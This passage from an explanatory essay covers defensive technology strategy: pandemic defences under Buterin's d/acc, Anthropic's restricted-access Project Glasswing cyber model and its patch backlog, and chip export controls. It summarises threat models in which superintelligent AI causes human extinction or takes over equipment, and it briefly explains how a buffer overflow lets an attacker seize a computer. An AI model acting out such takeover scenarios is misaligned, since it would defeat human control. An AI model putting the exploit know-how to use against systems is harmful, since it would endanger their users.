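Multiplying the effects is valid only if the measures act independently. If masks prevented only infections that clean air would have prevented anyway, the reproduction number would stay at 1.5. The combination also lets through 30% of transmission, so it can stop only viruses with a reproduction number of up to about 3.3. It could not stop measles, which has a reproduction number of 12 to 18.

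Both percentages are hard to achieve. Cleaning the air in a room does little to stop transmission between two people talking face to face. If a third of transmission happens at such close range, air cleaning has to prevent three-quarters of the rest to halve the total. One advantage of masks is that they work both when an infected person breathes out and when someone else breathes in. If 45% of people wear masks that block half the virus in each direction, and people mix at random, transmission falls to (1 − 0.45 × 0.5)², or 60% of what it was.

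Gaps in coverage do less damage here than gaps in a wall. If clean air reached only half of the places where people infect each other, the combined reproduction number would be 1.35, so the outbreak would still grow, but far more slowly than with masks alone.

### What trials have found

Ultraviolet light kills airborne microbes. The conventional kind can hurt skin and eyes, so engineers aim it above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, which has a shorter wavelength of around 222 nanometres, barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps can shine it directly into an occupied room. In 2022 British and American researchers tested such lamps in a room-sized chamber while a machine kept releasing bacteria. The lamps cut live bacteria in the air by more than 90%. They also produce a little ozone, which irritates the lungs, so the room still needs fresh air.

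Ultraviolet light kills microbes in test chambers, but the evidence that it prevents illness in people is mixed. The most encouraging result comes from a measles epidemic in 1941, when about 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms near Philadelphia that had conventional ultraviolet lamps, compared with about 54% in classrooms without them. Later trials in rural New York found much less benefit, perhaps because the pupils also shared crowded school buses. In 2025 researchers in South Australia reported a trial in four homes for the elderly, where the lamps had no statistically clear effect on respiratory infections by the trial's main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested a reduction of about 12%.

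Trials of air cleaning in single buildings probably understate the effect of universal adoption, because people keep catching infections elsewhere and bringing them in. But this larger effect is untested, since nobody has yet cleaned the air of a whole city.

A large trial in Bangladesh gave villages free masks and encouraged people to wear them. The share of people wearing them properly rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic Covid infections fell by about 9%. The 40% in the worked example is therefore optimistic for ordinary masks. Tight-fitting respirators filter much better, but they only help if people can tolerate wearing them.

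Adoption is also slow. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 41% of American school districts needed to update or replace heating and ventilation systems in at least half their schools. The main American society of ventilation engineers published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but it is voluntary unless a government writes it into law.

### Finding outbreaks early and making vaccines

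An unprotected outbreak with a reproduction number of 3 grows nearly fivefold in a week, so detecting it two weeks earlier means facing about one-twentieth as many new infections. Testing sewage can give that warning because people infected with many kinds of virus shed it before they see a doctor, or without ever seeing one. In 2022 scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered boosters to young children before anyone in the city had developed paralysis. Most sewage tests look for a known virus. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, run by the non-profit SecureBio, instead reads all the genetic material in its samples, which gives it a chance of detecting a new pathogen.

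Clean air makes early warning more useful. In the example outbreak, new infections per round would rise from 100 to a million in about six weeks without clean air, and in about 16 weeks with clean air alone. A vaccine that takes 100 days to make would be just in time to help in the slower outbreak, but far too late in the faster one.

Buterin hopes the world can get from detecting an outbreak to distributing a vaccine within a month, with people everywhere making it locally from public instructions and taking it as a spray. Vaccine design is already fast enough for this. Moderna settled on its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until 11 months later. Most of that time went on testing and on preparing to manufacture at scale, and public instructions would not remove the need to test whether a vaccine is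 safe. They could help others make one, since a Cape Town laboratory supported by the World Health Organization reproduced Moderna's vaccine in 2022 from published information, without the company's help.

Local vaccine production also matters because governments with money and factories took most of the early Covid doses. If every country can make a vaccine, no supplier can coerce others by withholding it.

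In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines all of this working together in 2042. Buildings filter their air, and cheap testers beep when they detect a new virus. About 60% of people respond by putting on a mask and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months. This is plausible only if filtering already prevents much of the transmission. Even if those 60% never infected anyone, the remaining 40% could sustain the epidemic if the reproduction number were above 2.5.

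### Who pays

A school that cleans its air also protects the pupils' grandparents, who contribute nothing to the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the equipment costs the school $100,000 and saves it $60,000 in staff absences, and saves the rest of the town $200,000. The town would gain overall, but a school that considers only its own budget will not buy the equipment. Economists call such protection a public good, and markets supply too little of it.

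Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thinks d/acc leaves this question open. He suspects that appealing to developers' values will not be enough unless safety also becomes more profitable. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and argues that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

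Buterin has paid for some of this work himself from a windfall. In 2021 he received a huge amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave much of it to CryptoRelief, a charity fighting Covid in India. According to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*, $100 million later went towards preventing the next pandemic. Buterin's fund, Balvi, supports research on far-ultraviolet light, air filters, rapid tests, vaccines and early detection. It gave $9.4 million to the University of Maryland to study ultraviolet air disinfection and $15 million to UC San Diego for an institute on airborne disease. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, lists similar grants of $3.4 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory and about $755,000 for a far-ultraviolet study in Pretoria.

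These are small sums. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Covid to cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, and $100 million is less than a thousandth of 1% of that. It is also a little awkward for a decentralised programme to depend on one rich man's choices, though, as Sandberg points out, protective projects need only one funder who sees their value to get started.

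Balvi requires the projects it funds to publish their designs. Buterin thinks this earns public trust and keeps control dispersed. But publishing designs makes it harder to earn the large profits that Nielsen has in mind. Governments could reconcile openness with profit by promising to buy a successful vaccine at a generous price if its maker publishes the recipe.

Buterin has also promoted ways for many people to decide together where money should go. In quadratic funding, donors give to the projects they like and a central pool tops up their gifts in a way that favours projects with broad support. The formula takes the square root of each gift, adds the roots and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and the pool adds nothing.

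The quadratic funding formula does not distinguish protection from harm. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin observes that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. He once proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many people hated the idea. Quadratic funding also came to reward popularity, which favours a well-known app over an obscure component that hundreds of apps depend on, or over a laboratory that tests sewage.

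Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. They answer only a random sample of these questions, and anyone can enter an AI model that answers the rest. The models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. This may spread money more sensibly among existing projects, but someone still has to supply the money.

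Liability law could make other people contribute to protection. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests suing the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, which would give laboratories a reason to secure their machines. This incentive is limited because a company worth $10 million can't lose more than that, even if its carelessness causes $1 trillion in damage. Compulsory insurance would help because insurers could require precautions, but no insurer could cover the full cost of a severe pandemic.

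### Disagreement about what counts as defensive

People have to agree on which technologies are defensive before funding them. Nielsen found the same confident disagreement about brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, as about missile shields. Some people say the interfaces are obviously defensive because they could help humans keep up with AI, while others say they are obviously offensive because a company or government could use them to influence or dominate people. Buterin is in the first group, although he worries about the dangers and wants open-source developers to take the lead.

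People also disagree about surveillance. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed it among the technologies that reduce risk, because it helps enforce rules, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Even vaccines can be disputed if an army develops them as part of a biological weapons programme, though Nielsen thinks they are clearly defensive on balance.

Defensive research can also give attackers useful knowledge. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) say in *Biosecurity Strategy* that synthesising a pathogen now costs less than $100,000. They cite Canadian researchers who rebuilt an extinct relative of smallpox from mail-order DNA. The researchers wanted to develop a better smallpox vaccine, but their work also showed that people could recreate such a virus.

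Buterin replies in *My techno-optimism* that a principle can be useful even if its edges are unclear. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce or increase freedom, but few conclude that freedom is a useless idea. This is a reasonable reply for a funder choosing between air filters and new virus strains, but it doesn't help one considering brain implants, where the disagreement is about the core technology rather than borderline uses. Funders can start with clear cases such as air filters, sewage monitoring and masks. These need much more money than they have, so nobody has to settle the argument about brain implants first.

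Nielsen also has doubts about decentralisation. In principle anyone can modify an open-source web browser, but very few people have the skill or time, so most accept what its makers give them. By this standard, a published vaccine recipe gives power to people with laboratories. Masks and portable air filters avoid this problem better than anything else on Buterin's list, because an ordinary household can use them without knowing how to design them.

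### Whether defences can arrive in time

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who worry about AI safety. They argued that his programme might work if strong AI were 50 years away, but that AI could match humans within three years and far surpass them three years after that. In their view, people could not build all these defences so quickly, so they would also have to slow down dangerous work.

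The objection has grown stronger since Buterin answered it in January 2025. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes people who think superintelligent AI may be less than three years away, and who expect biological and other dangers to arrive well before society can adapt. He has only medium confidence in his own views about where AI is heading. Scharfman and Strahle warn that AI tools for biology may improve as fast as computers have, while physical defences will not.

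Some defences against pandemics take much longer to deploy than others. If owners replace 3% of ventilation systems a year, renewing them all will take more than 30 years, but a school can buy portable filters in a week. Reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion at about $30 each, and a government could probably stockpile them within a few years. A country that gave priority to the faster defences could be much better protected before the end of the decade.

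AI can speed up defensive work too. *Google DeepMind Is Preparing For AI's Biggest Risk* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Google is giving governments and researchers wider access to some of its AI tools as concern about biological risks grows. But AI can design a vaccine much faster than anyone can test it on people or manufacture a billion doses. Buterin also proposes gaining time, if necessary by using the chip signatures to pause most large-scale AI for a year or two. He thereby accepts much of the critics' case, since he no longer relies on defence alone.

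In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a survey of strategies from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defence can keep up even then. If dangerous AI spreads to many people, some of them will be terrorists who are willing to die, so threats of retaliation won't stop them. The rest of the world would need a working defence against every kind of weapon they might use. If there were five kinds, and each defence had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 59%. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons in particular look much easier to make than to stop.

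A single defence can protect against many weapons. A vaccine protects against one disease or a few related ones, but a filter removes airborne particles whatever virus they carry, including one nobody has seen before. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* also describes screening orders for synthetic DNA, a precaution that works at an earlier stage. An attacker would have to get past the screening and then the filters.

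Broad defences may also deter people whom the threat of retaliation can't, because even someone willing to die may not want to die for an attack that fails. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) base their plan for American biosecurity on this kind of deterrence. They also want better ways to trace an attack to its source, which would help deter governments. But filters don't protect against diseases spread through food or insects, or against other kinds of weapon, so Barnett and Scher's objection still applies to the programme as a whole.

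A harder problem is that some disasters may allow no second try. Buterin is optimistic partly because newer technology has fixed problems that older technology caused, such as city smog and damage to the ozone layer. In *The Problem*, also from MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction, leaving nobody to develop a fix. Buterin also thinks extinction is possible. Clean air would not protect people from an AI that could kill them in many other ways.

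Nielsen raises a similar possibility that doesn't depend on AI having its own goals. There may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilisation and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. The only protection would be to keep everyone from learning the recipe. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but otherwise a good start that misses the main long-run problem. Buterin's programme offers no real protection against this danger, and his preference for openness could make it worse.

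Vitalik Buterin and his critics differ most in practice over public access to AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, Buterin wants public access combined with distributed defences and international oversight, partly because it would give more people defensive tools. Barnett and Scher warn that releasing highly capable models would help people make biological weapons. Both effects are likely, and which is larger depends on which defences exist when a model is released. In a country with clean indoor air, stockpiled respirators and screened DNA orders, a public model that could provide detailed information about viruses would be much less dangerous than it would be now. Developers could therefore publish most of their models and hold back the ones most useful for making pathogens until those protections are in place.

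## Giving cyber defenders the strongest AI first

Since April 2026 Anthropic has held back its best models for finding software flaws and offered them first to organisations that defend important software. OpenAI has done something similar. This resembles the idea of withholding models that could help make pathogens until protections are in place, except that here the withheld model is supposed to help build the protections. This approach is the main current test of advantage by access, because the same models would be just as useful to a criminal gang or a hostile army.

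### One search, two uses

Many security flaws are small oversights. For example, a program may set aside space for a name of 100 letters but never check the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and someone who chooses the extra letters carefully may be able to take over the computer. An AI model looks for such mistakes much as a human expert does, by reading the code, guessing where a check is missing and running the program to test the guess. A defender can use the result to write a repair, known as a patch, and an attacker can use it to break in. Blocking only the dangerous use is difficult because defenders also want proof that a flaw is real before they spend a day repairing it.

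If everyone had such a model tomorrow, attackers would probably gain more at first. Corsi and colleagues point out that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything. An attacker needs one unpatched computer, while defenders have to write the patch, test it and persuade millions of people to install it. But once people have installed the patch, an attacker with the same model can no longer use that flaw against them. A head start of a few months could therefore give defenders a lasting gain, just as the state in the defence model used its lead to build fortifications.

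### Choosing which defenders come first

Researchers gave this strategy a name, differential access, and a detailed framework in 2025. Under the framework, a company first grades its model by the human expertise it can match, on a scale from no security skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's strongest skill sets the grade, so weak results elsewhere can't hide a dangerous one. The grade then points towards one of three approaches:

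| Approach | Risk from the model | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| **Promote access** | Lower | Anyone, with subsidies or other help for important defenders |
| **Manage access** | Medium | Vetted users, with fewer restrictions for the most trusted |
| **Deny by default** | Highest, such as giving a small gang the abilities of a state | A few closely monitored defenders |

Even the strictest approach normally gives some defenders access to the model. If nobody could use it defensively, everyone would be unprepared when a rival built or stole a similar one.

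The company also sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used free software, and picks the defenders best placed to achieve it. It considers how much damage a successful attack on each organisation would do, and whether the organisation could use the model competently and protect it from theft. Makers of operating systems and large cloud companies, which the framework calls keystone defenders, score high on both counts. Many water and power companies are just as important but lack the staff, so they need help as well as access. Independent security researchers are less critical as targets, but they can repair software that many people use. The framework calls them force multipliers and puts them second in line, after the two more critical groups.

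A company with a very capable model might give an operating system maker almost unrestricted use of it. It might let a small security firm use the model to confirm that a flaw is real but not to plan an attack that exploits it, and keep the usual safeguards on for everyone else. A water company might be better off without direct access if a trusted expert used the model to test its network and sent it a list of repairs.

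### Who got the restricted model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first large programme of this kind on 7 April. Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later broke the HAWK signature system, because it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to scan their own code and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

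Early on, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine remotely. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The people who maintain each project had patched both flaws before the announcement.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, covering power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

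Anthropic then looked for ways to share the defensive benefits without sharing the model. It released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with blocks on security work that attackers could also use. In August it began putting the restricted model inside other companies' security products, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers of these products receive a patch or an alert but can't ask the model to write an attack, which makes the technology much more useful for defence than for attack. This doesn't completely separate the two uses, because a company's code usually contains open-source parts that thousands of others use, and a patch for one of those parts also shows where everyone else is vulnerable.

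OpenAI adopted a similar policy on 30 April, when it restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders (AppSec Santa, 2026). It had earlier mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the same source. Google joined Glasswing, but since before 2026 it had also been running its own AI tools on open-source projects and offering the maintainers finished patches. This approach is slower to expand, but it leaves maintainers with less work.

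### What they found and what got fixed

By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to being asked to take so much on trust and denied that Mythos was better at this work than other models.

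The figures for open-source software are public, because Anthropic scans it directly and keeps a running count. On 2 November 2026 the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) showed a steep drop from finding to fixing:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
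| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted even fewer repairs. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained that the 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger labels "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but it is only 12% of the flaws reported.

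VulnCheck also overstates one part of its case. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity treats a jump in duplicate entries as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings, so most of the jump reflects Anthropic's double counting. Other people do sometimes find a flaw before Anthropic reports it. VulnCheck noted in June that a company called AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. A criminal could also find a flaw first and keep it secret.

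Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were less than 90 days old, the time it normally gives maintainers before publishing details. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count missed those patches. Maintainers were also already overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the first explanation no longer applied to flaws reported in the spring, and the third looked stronger. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the next 164 days, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and released about three patches a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled to nearly 4,500, and clearing them at that pace would take almost four years.

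Some of those reports will need no patch. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that check. Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that moves data on billions of devices. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited assessment. VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October, which sends unreviewed findings to projects.

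### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers have so far ignored most flaws, which may limit the harm from the backlog. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. But at that share, the 2026 total means roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, up from fewer than 700. The share could also rise if AI makes it easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

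Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 recorded flaws he could credit to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the company had exaggerated the danger. At the usual rate, attackers would have used about six. The difference is too small to show much, especially as many of the flaws are recent. The number would also be low if the programme were working and people were patching flaws before attackers noticed them.

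Large companies have kept up much better than volunteers. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft can assign engineers to the work and send patches to most of its customers automatically. Anthropic saw the same contrast in its own products. In three weeks last spring, businesses used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that they were mostly repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

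This comparison also weakens the case for withholding models. If businesses can repair thousands of flaws with a model anyone can buy, many defenders need engineers and a way to release patches quickly more than they need Mythos. The restricted model matters most for subtle flaws that public models miss, and outsiders don't yet have enough detail to say how many there are.

### The race between repair and imitation

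A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before rivals catch up. Suppose a strong model finds 1,000 serious flaws in open-source software almost at once. Maintainers patch 50 a month, users take two months to install each patch, and attackers get an equally good model after eight months. Only patches released in the first six months arrive in time, so 300 flaws are closed and 700 are open to attack. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

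| Change | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| The model finds flaws twice as fast | 300 |
| Users install patches in two weeks | 375 |
| The lead lasts four months longer | 500 |
| Maintainers patch 100 a month | 600 |

Faster searching doesn't help here because the maintainers already know of more flaws than they can repair. It can even do harm by producing false reports. If maintainers spend a fifth of their time reading them, they patch 40 flaws a month instead of 50, and the total falls to 240.

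Fixing flaws in the right order could make up for a shortage of time. If only 100 of the 1,000 flaws are dangerous and maintainers fix those first, users will have installed all 100 patches within four months. But maintainers need to know which flaws are dangerous. If the model labels 900 as urgent, including the 100 that matter, and maintainers work through them in no particular order, they would close only about 33 of the dangerous ones in time. The real labels may be nearly that unhelpful. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

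In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. At the current rate, the open-source backlog would take far longer to clear. Anthropic is therefore shifting its support from finding flaws to repairing them, and many partners now have the model write patches too. A maintainer still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else, but checking a good patch is usually quicker than writing one.

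### Who counts as a defender

Programmes like Glasswing favour large companies, partly for good reasons. A single fix in Windows protects more than a billion devices, and a company with a strong security team is less likely to let someone steal its access. But the companies also gain commercially, because security firms now compete partly on which models they can use. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the power this gives the two laboratories. A small hospital depends on its suppliers being on the list. The August plan to put the model inside existing products should help the hospital more than any further round of invitations, if it can afford those products.

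For volunteer maintainers, lack of time is a more serious problem than lack of access to AI. Anthropic's initial $4 million in donations would pay about 20 engineers for a year at $200,000 each, while the $100 million in credits could fund an enormous amount of searching for flaws. A further $35 million for open-source security, announced in August, also comes as credits, though it is meant largely for patching. OSS Scanner is free and optional, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, which leaves out the projects in most trouble. Since late October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public because its maintainers were receiving too many reports. This saves the maintainers time, but it also lets attackers read about those flaws before there is a patch. Anthropic could do more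 for these projects by paying maintainers and sending fewer, better-checked reports with patches attached.

The laboratories also have to judge who is trustworthy. Since October Anthropic has sorted applicants into three tiers, and individuals can get only the lowest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the grounds for turning organisations away, including doubts about who they are, a main business other than cyber defence, and laws in their country that could force them to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. These are sensible tests of whether someone might misuse the model, but applicants have to trust Anthropic to apply them fairly, and Anthropic can withdraw access.

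The American government also helps review every new applicant for the top tier. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all access to its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It also runs some of the world's most capable hacking agencies, so it isn't a neutral judge of who needs protection. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over such work. That would reduce the company's conflict of interest, but a body that depended on the government's approval would still have trouble admitting a Chinese hospital.

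Repairing shared software avoids much of this problem. When a maintainer fixes OpenSSL, the Chinese hospital can install the patch without applying to anyone. A hostile army can install it too, but the patch does little to help it attack. If the laboratories used more of their lead to repair open-source software, and less to help selected companies protect their own systems, the laboratories' mistakes about whom to trust would do less damage.

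## Keeping advanced chips and AI with democracies

Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a months-long head start in one field. A much more ambitious plan would give democracies a lead in AI as a whole, which they would use to settle their contest with authoritarian governments, preferably without war. Advanced AI would strengthen any government that had it, so the plan depends on advantage by access, on a larger scale than any case so far.

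### Two versions of the plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer the benefits of AI (the carrot) to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace and hoped it could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the main passage in his reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

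Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a starker version the same year in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligent AI would compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000, largely because the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he writes, it would offer to stay out of China's internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI in exchange for China accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

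Aschenbrenner also wants the lead because it would leave time for safety work. A country two years ahead could spend six months checking that it can control its AI, but it would probably rush if it were only two months ahead. He doubts that a treaty could replace the lead, because a country that cheated for a few months might gain a decisive advantage. American and Soviet leaders could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much from a secret crash programme.

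Other proposals also start with cooperation among allies. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues urge the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a five-phase allied project that leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase.

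### Why a rival might refuse

These plans can bring peace only if the coalition gains a lead, turns it into security, makes an offer its rivals will accept, and then keeps its promises.

As in the defence model, military superiority protects the coalition only until rivals catch up, unless the coalition has used that time to secure something more lasting.

The offer is harder to get right than its supporters suggest. Suppose a rival government values the deal at 60 if the coalition keeps its word and at 0 if it doesn't, and values holding out at 30. It will accept only if it thinks the coalition is more than 50% likely to keep its word. A larger coalition lead might cut the value of holding out to 12, so that anything above 20% would be enough. But the same lead would leave the rival unable to punish a broken promise, giving it good reason to trust the coalition less.

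Amodei's later writing could also make Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference less believable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei says that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and he supports helping democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". That might be very good for the people living under those governments, but a Chinese leader who expected it would value the deal at far less than 60, and might prefer to sabotage American data centres before the lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for such first strikes.

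In June 2026 Amodei described more open terms for a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely, defend one another and keep full authority over their own affairs. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against abuses by their own governments. The coalition would start with democracies, then admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally every country would join. Membership would therefore depend partly on conduct, which fits the definition of a cooperative actor better than a fixed list of friendly governments would. The founding members would still judge everyone else's conduct as well as their own.

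### What the chip controls have done

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips before anyone called such a plan an "entente". In October 2022 the Commerce Department required licences to export certain advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts to China. The department also barred Americans from supporting the production of certain semiconductors in Chinese factories, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three layers of restrictions that the government built up over two years, first on the chips, then on the tools for making them, and then on the components for making the tools.

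The restrictions seem to have left China short of computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites Chinese executives who say a shortage of chips is their main constraint. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The executives have no obvious reason to invent a shortage, except perhaps to persuade Washington to relax the rules.

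Chinese companies get around the controls mainly by smuggling chips and by using chips in third countries. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chips that report their location could make smuggling harder. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to change this, but the Senate had not passed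 the bill by May.

American policy has also changed direction several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. The government banned it in April 2025, then announced three months later that it would allow sales, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records that in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a payment to the American government. China's government then encouraged its companies to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary. After the Commerce Department loosened its rules on the H200 in January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years, according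 to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. The bill was still pending in June.

The controls have affected friendly countries too. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most of the world could buy. The limits covered Poland, a democracy and NATO member. The Trump administration dropped the scheme that May. A coalition that promises to share chips freely will find it harder to recruit countries that can't predict what they will be allowed to buy.

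### Learning from American models

A company can also catch up by distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Good worked answers to hard problems are expensive to produce, so copying them saves a lot of money and research. The company still needs a capable model to train and enough chips to train it.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026). Anthropic had already complained that Chinese laboratories were using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

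Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) notes that the practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. The officials' defence of the technique is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

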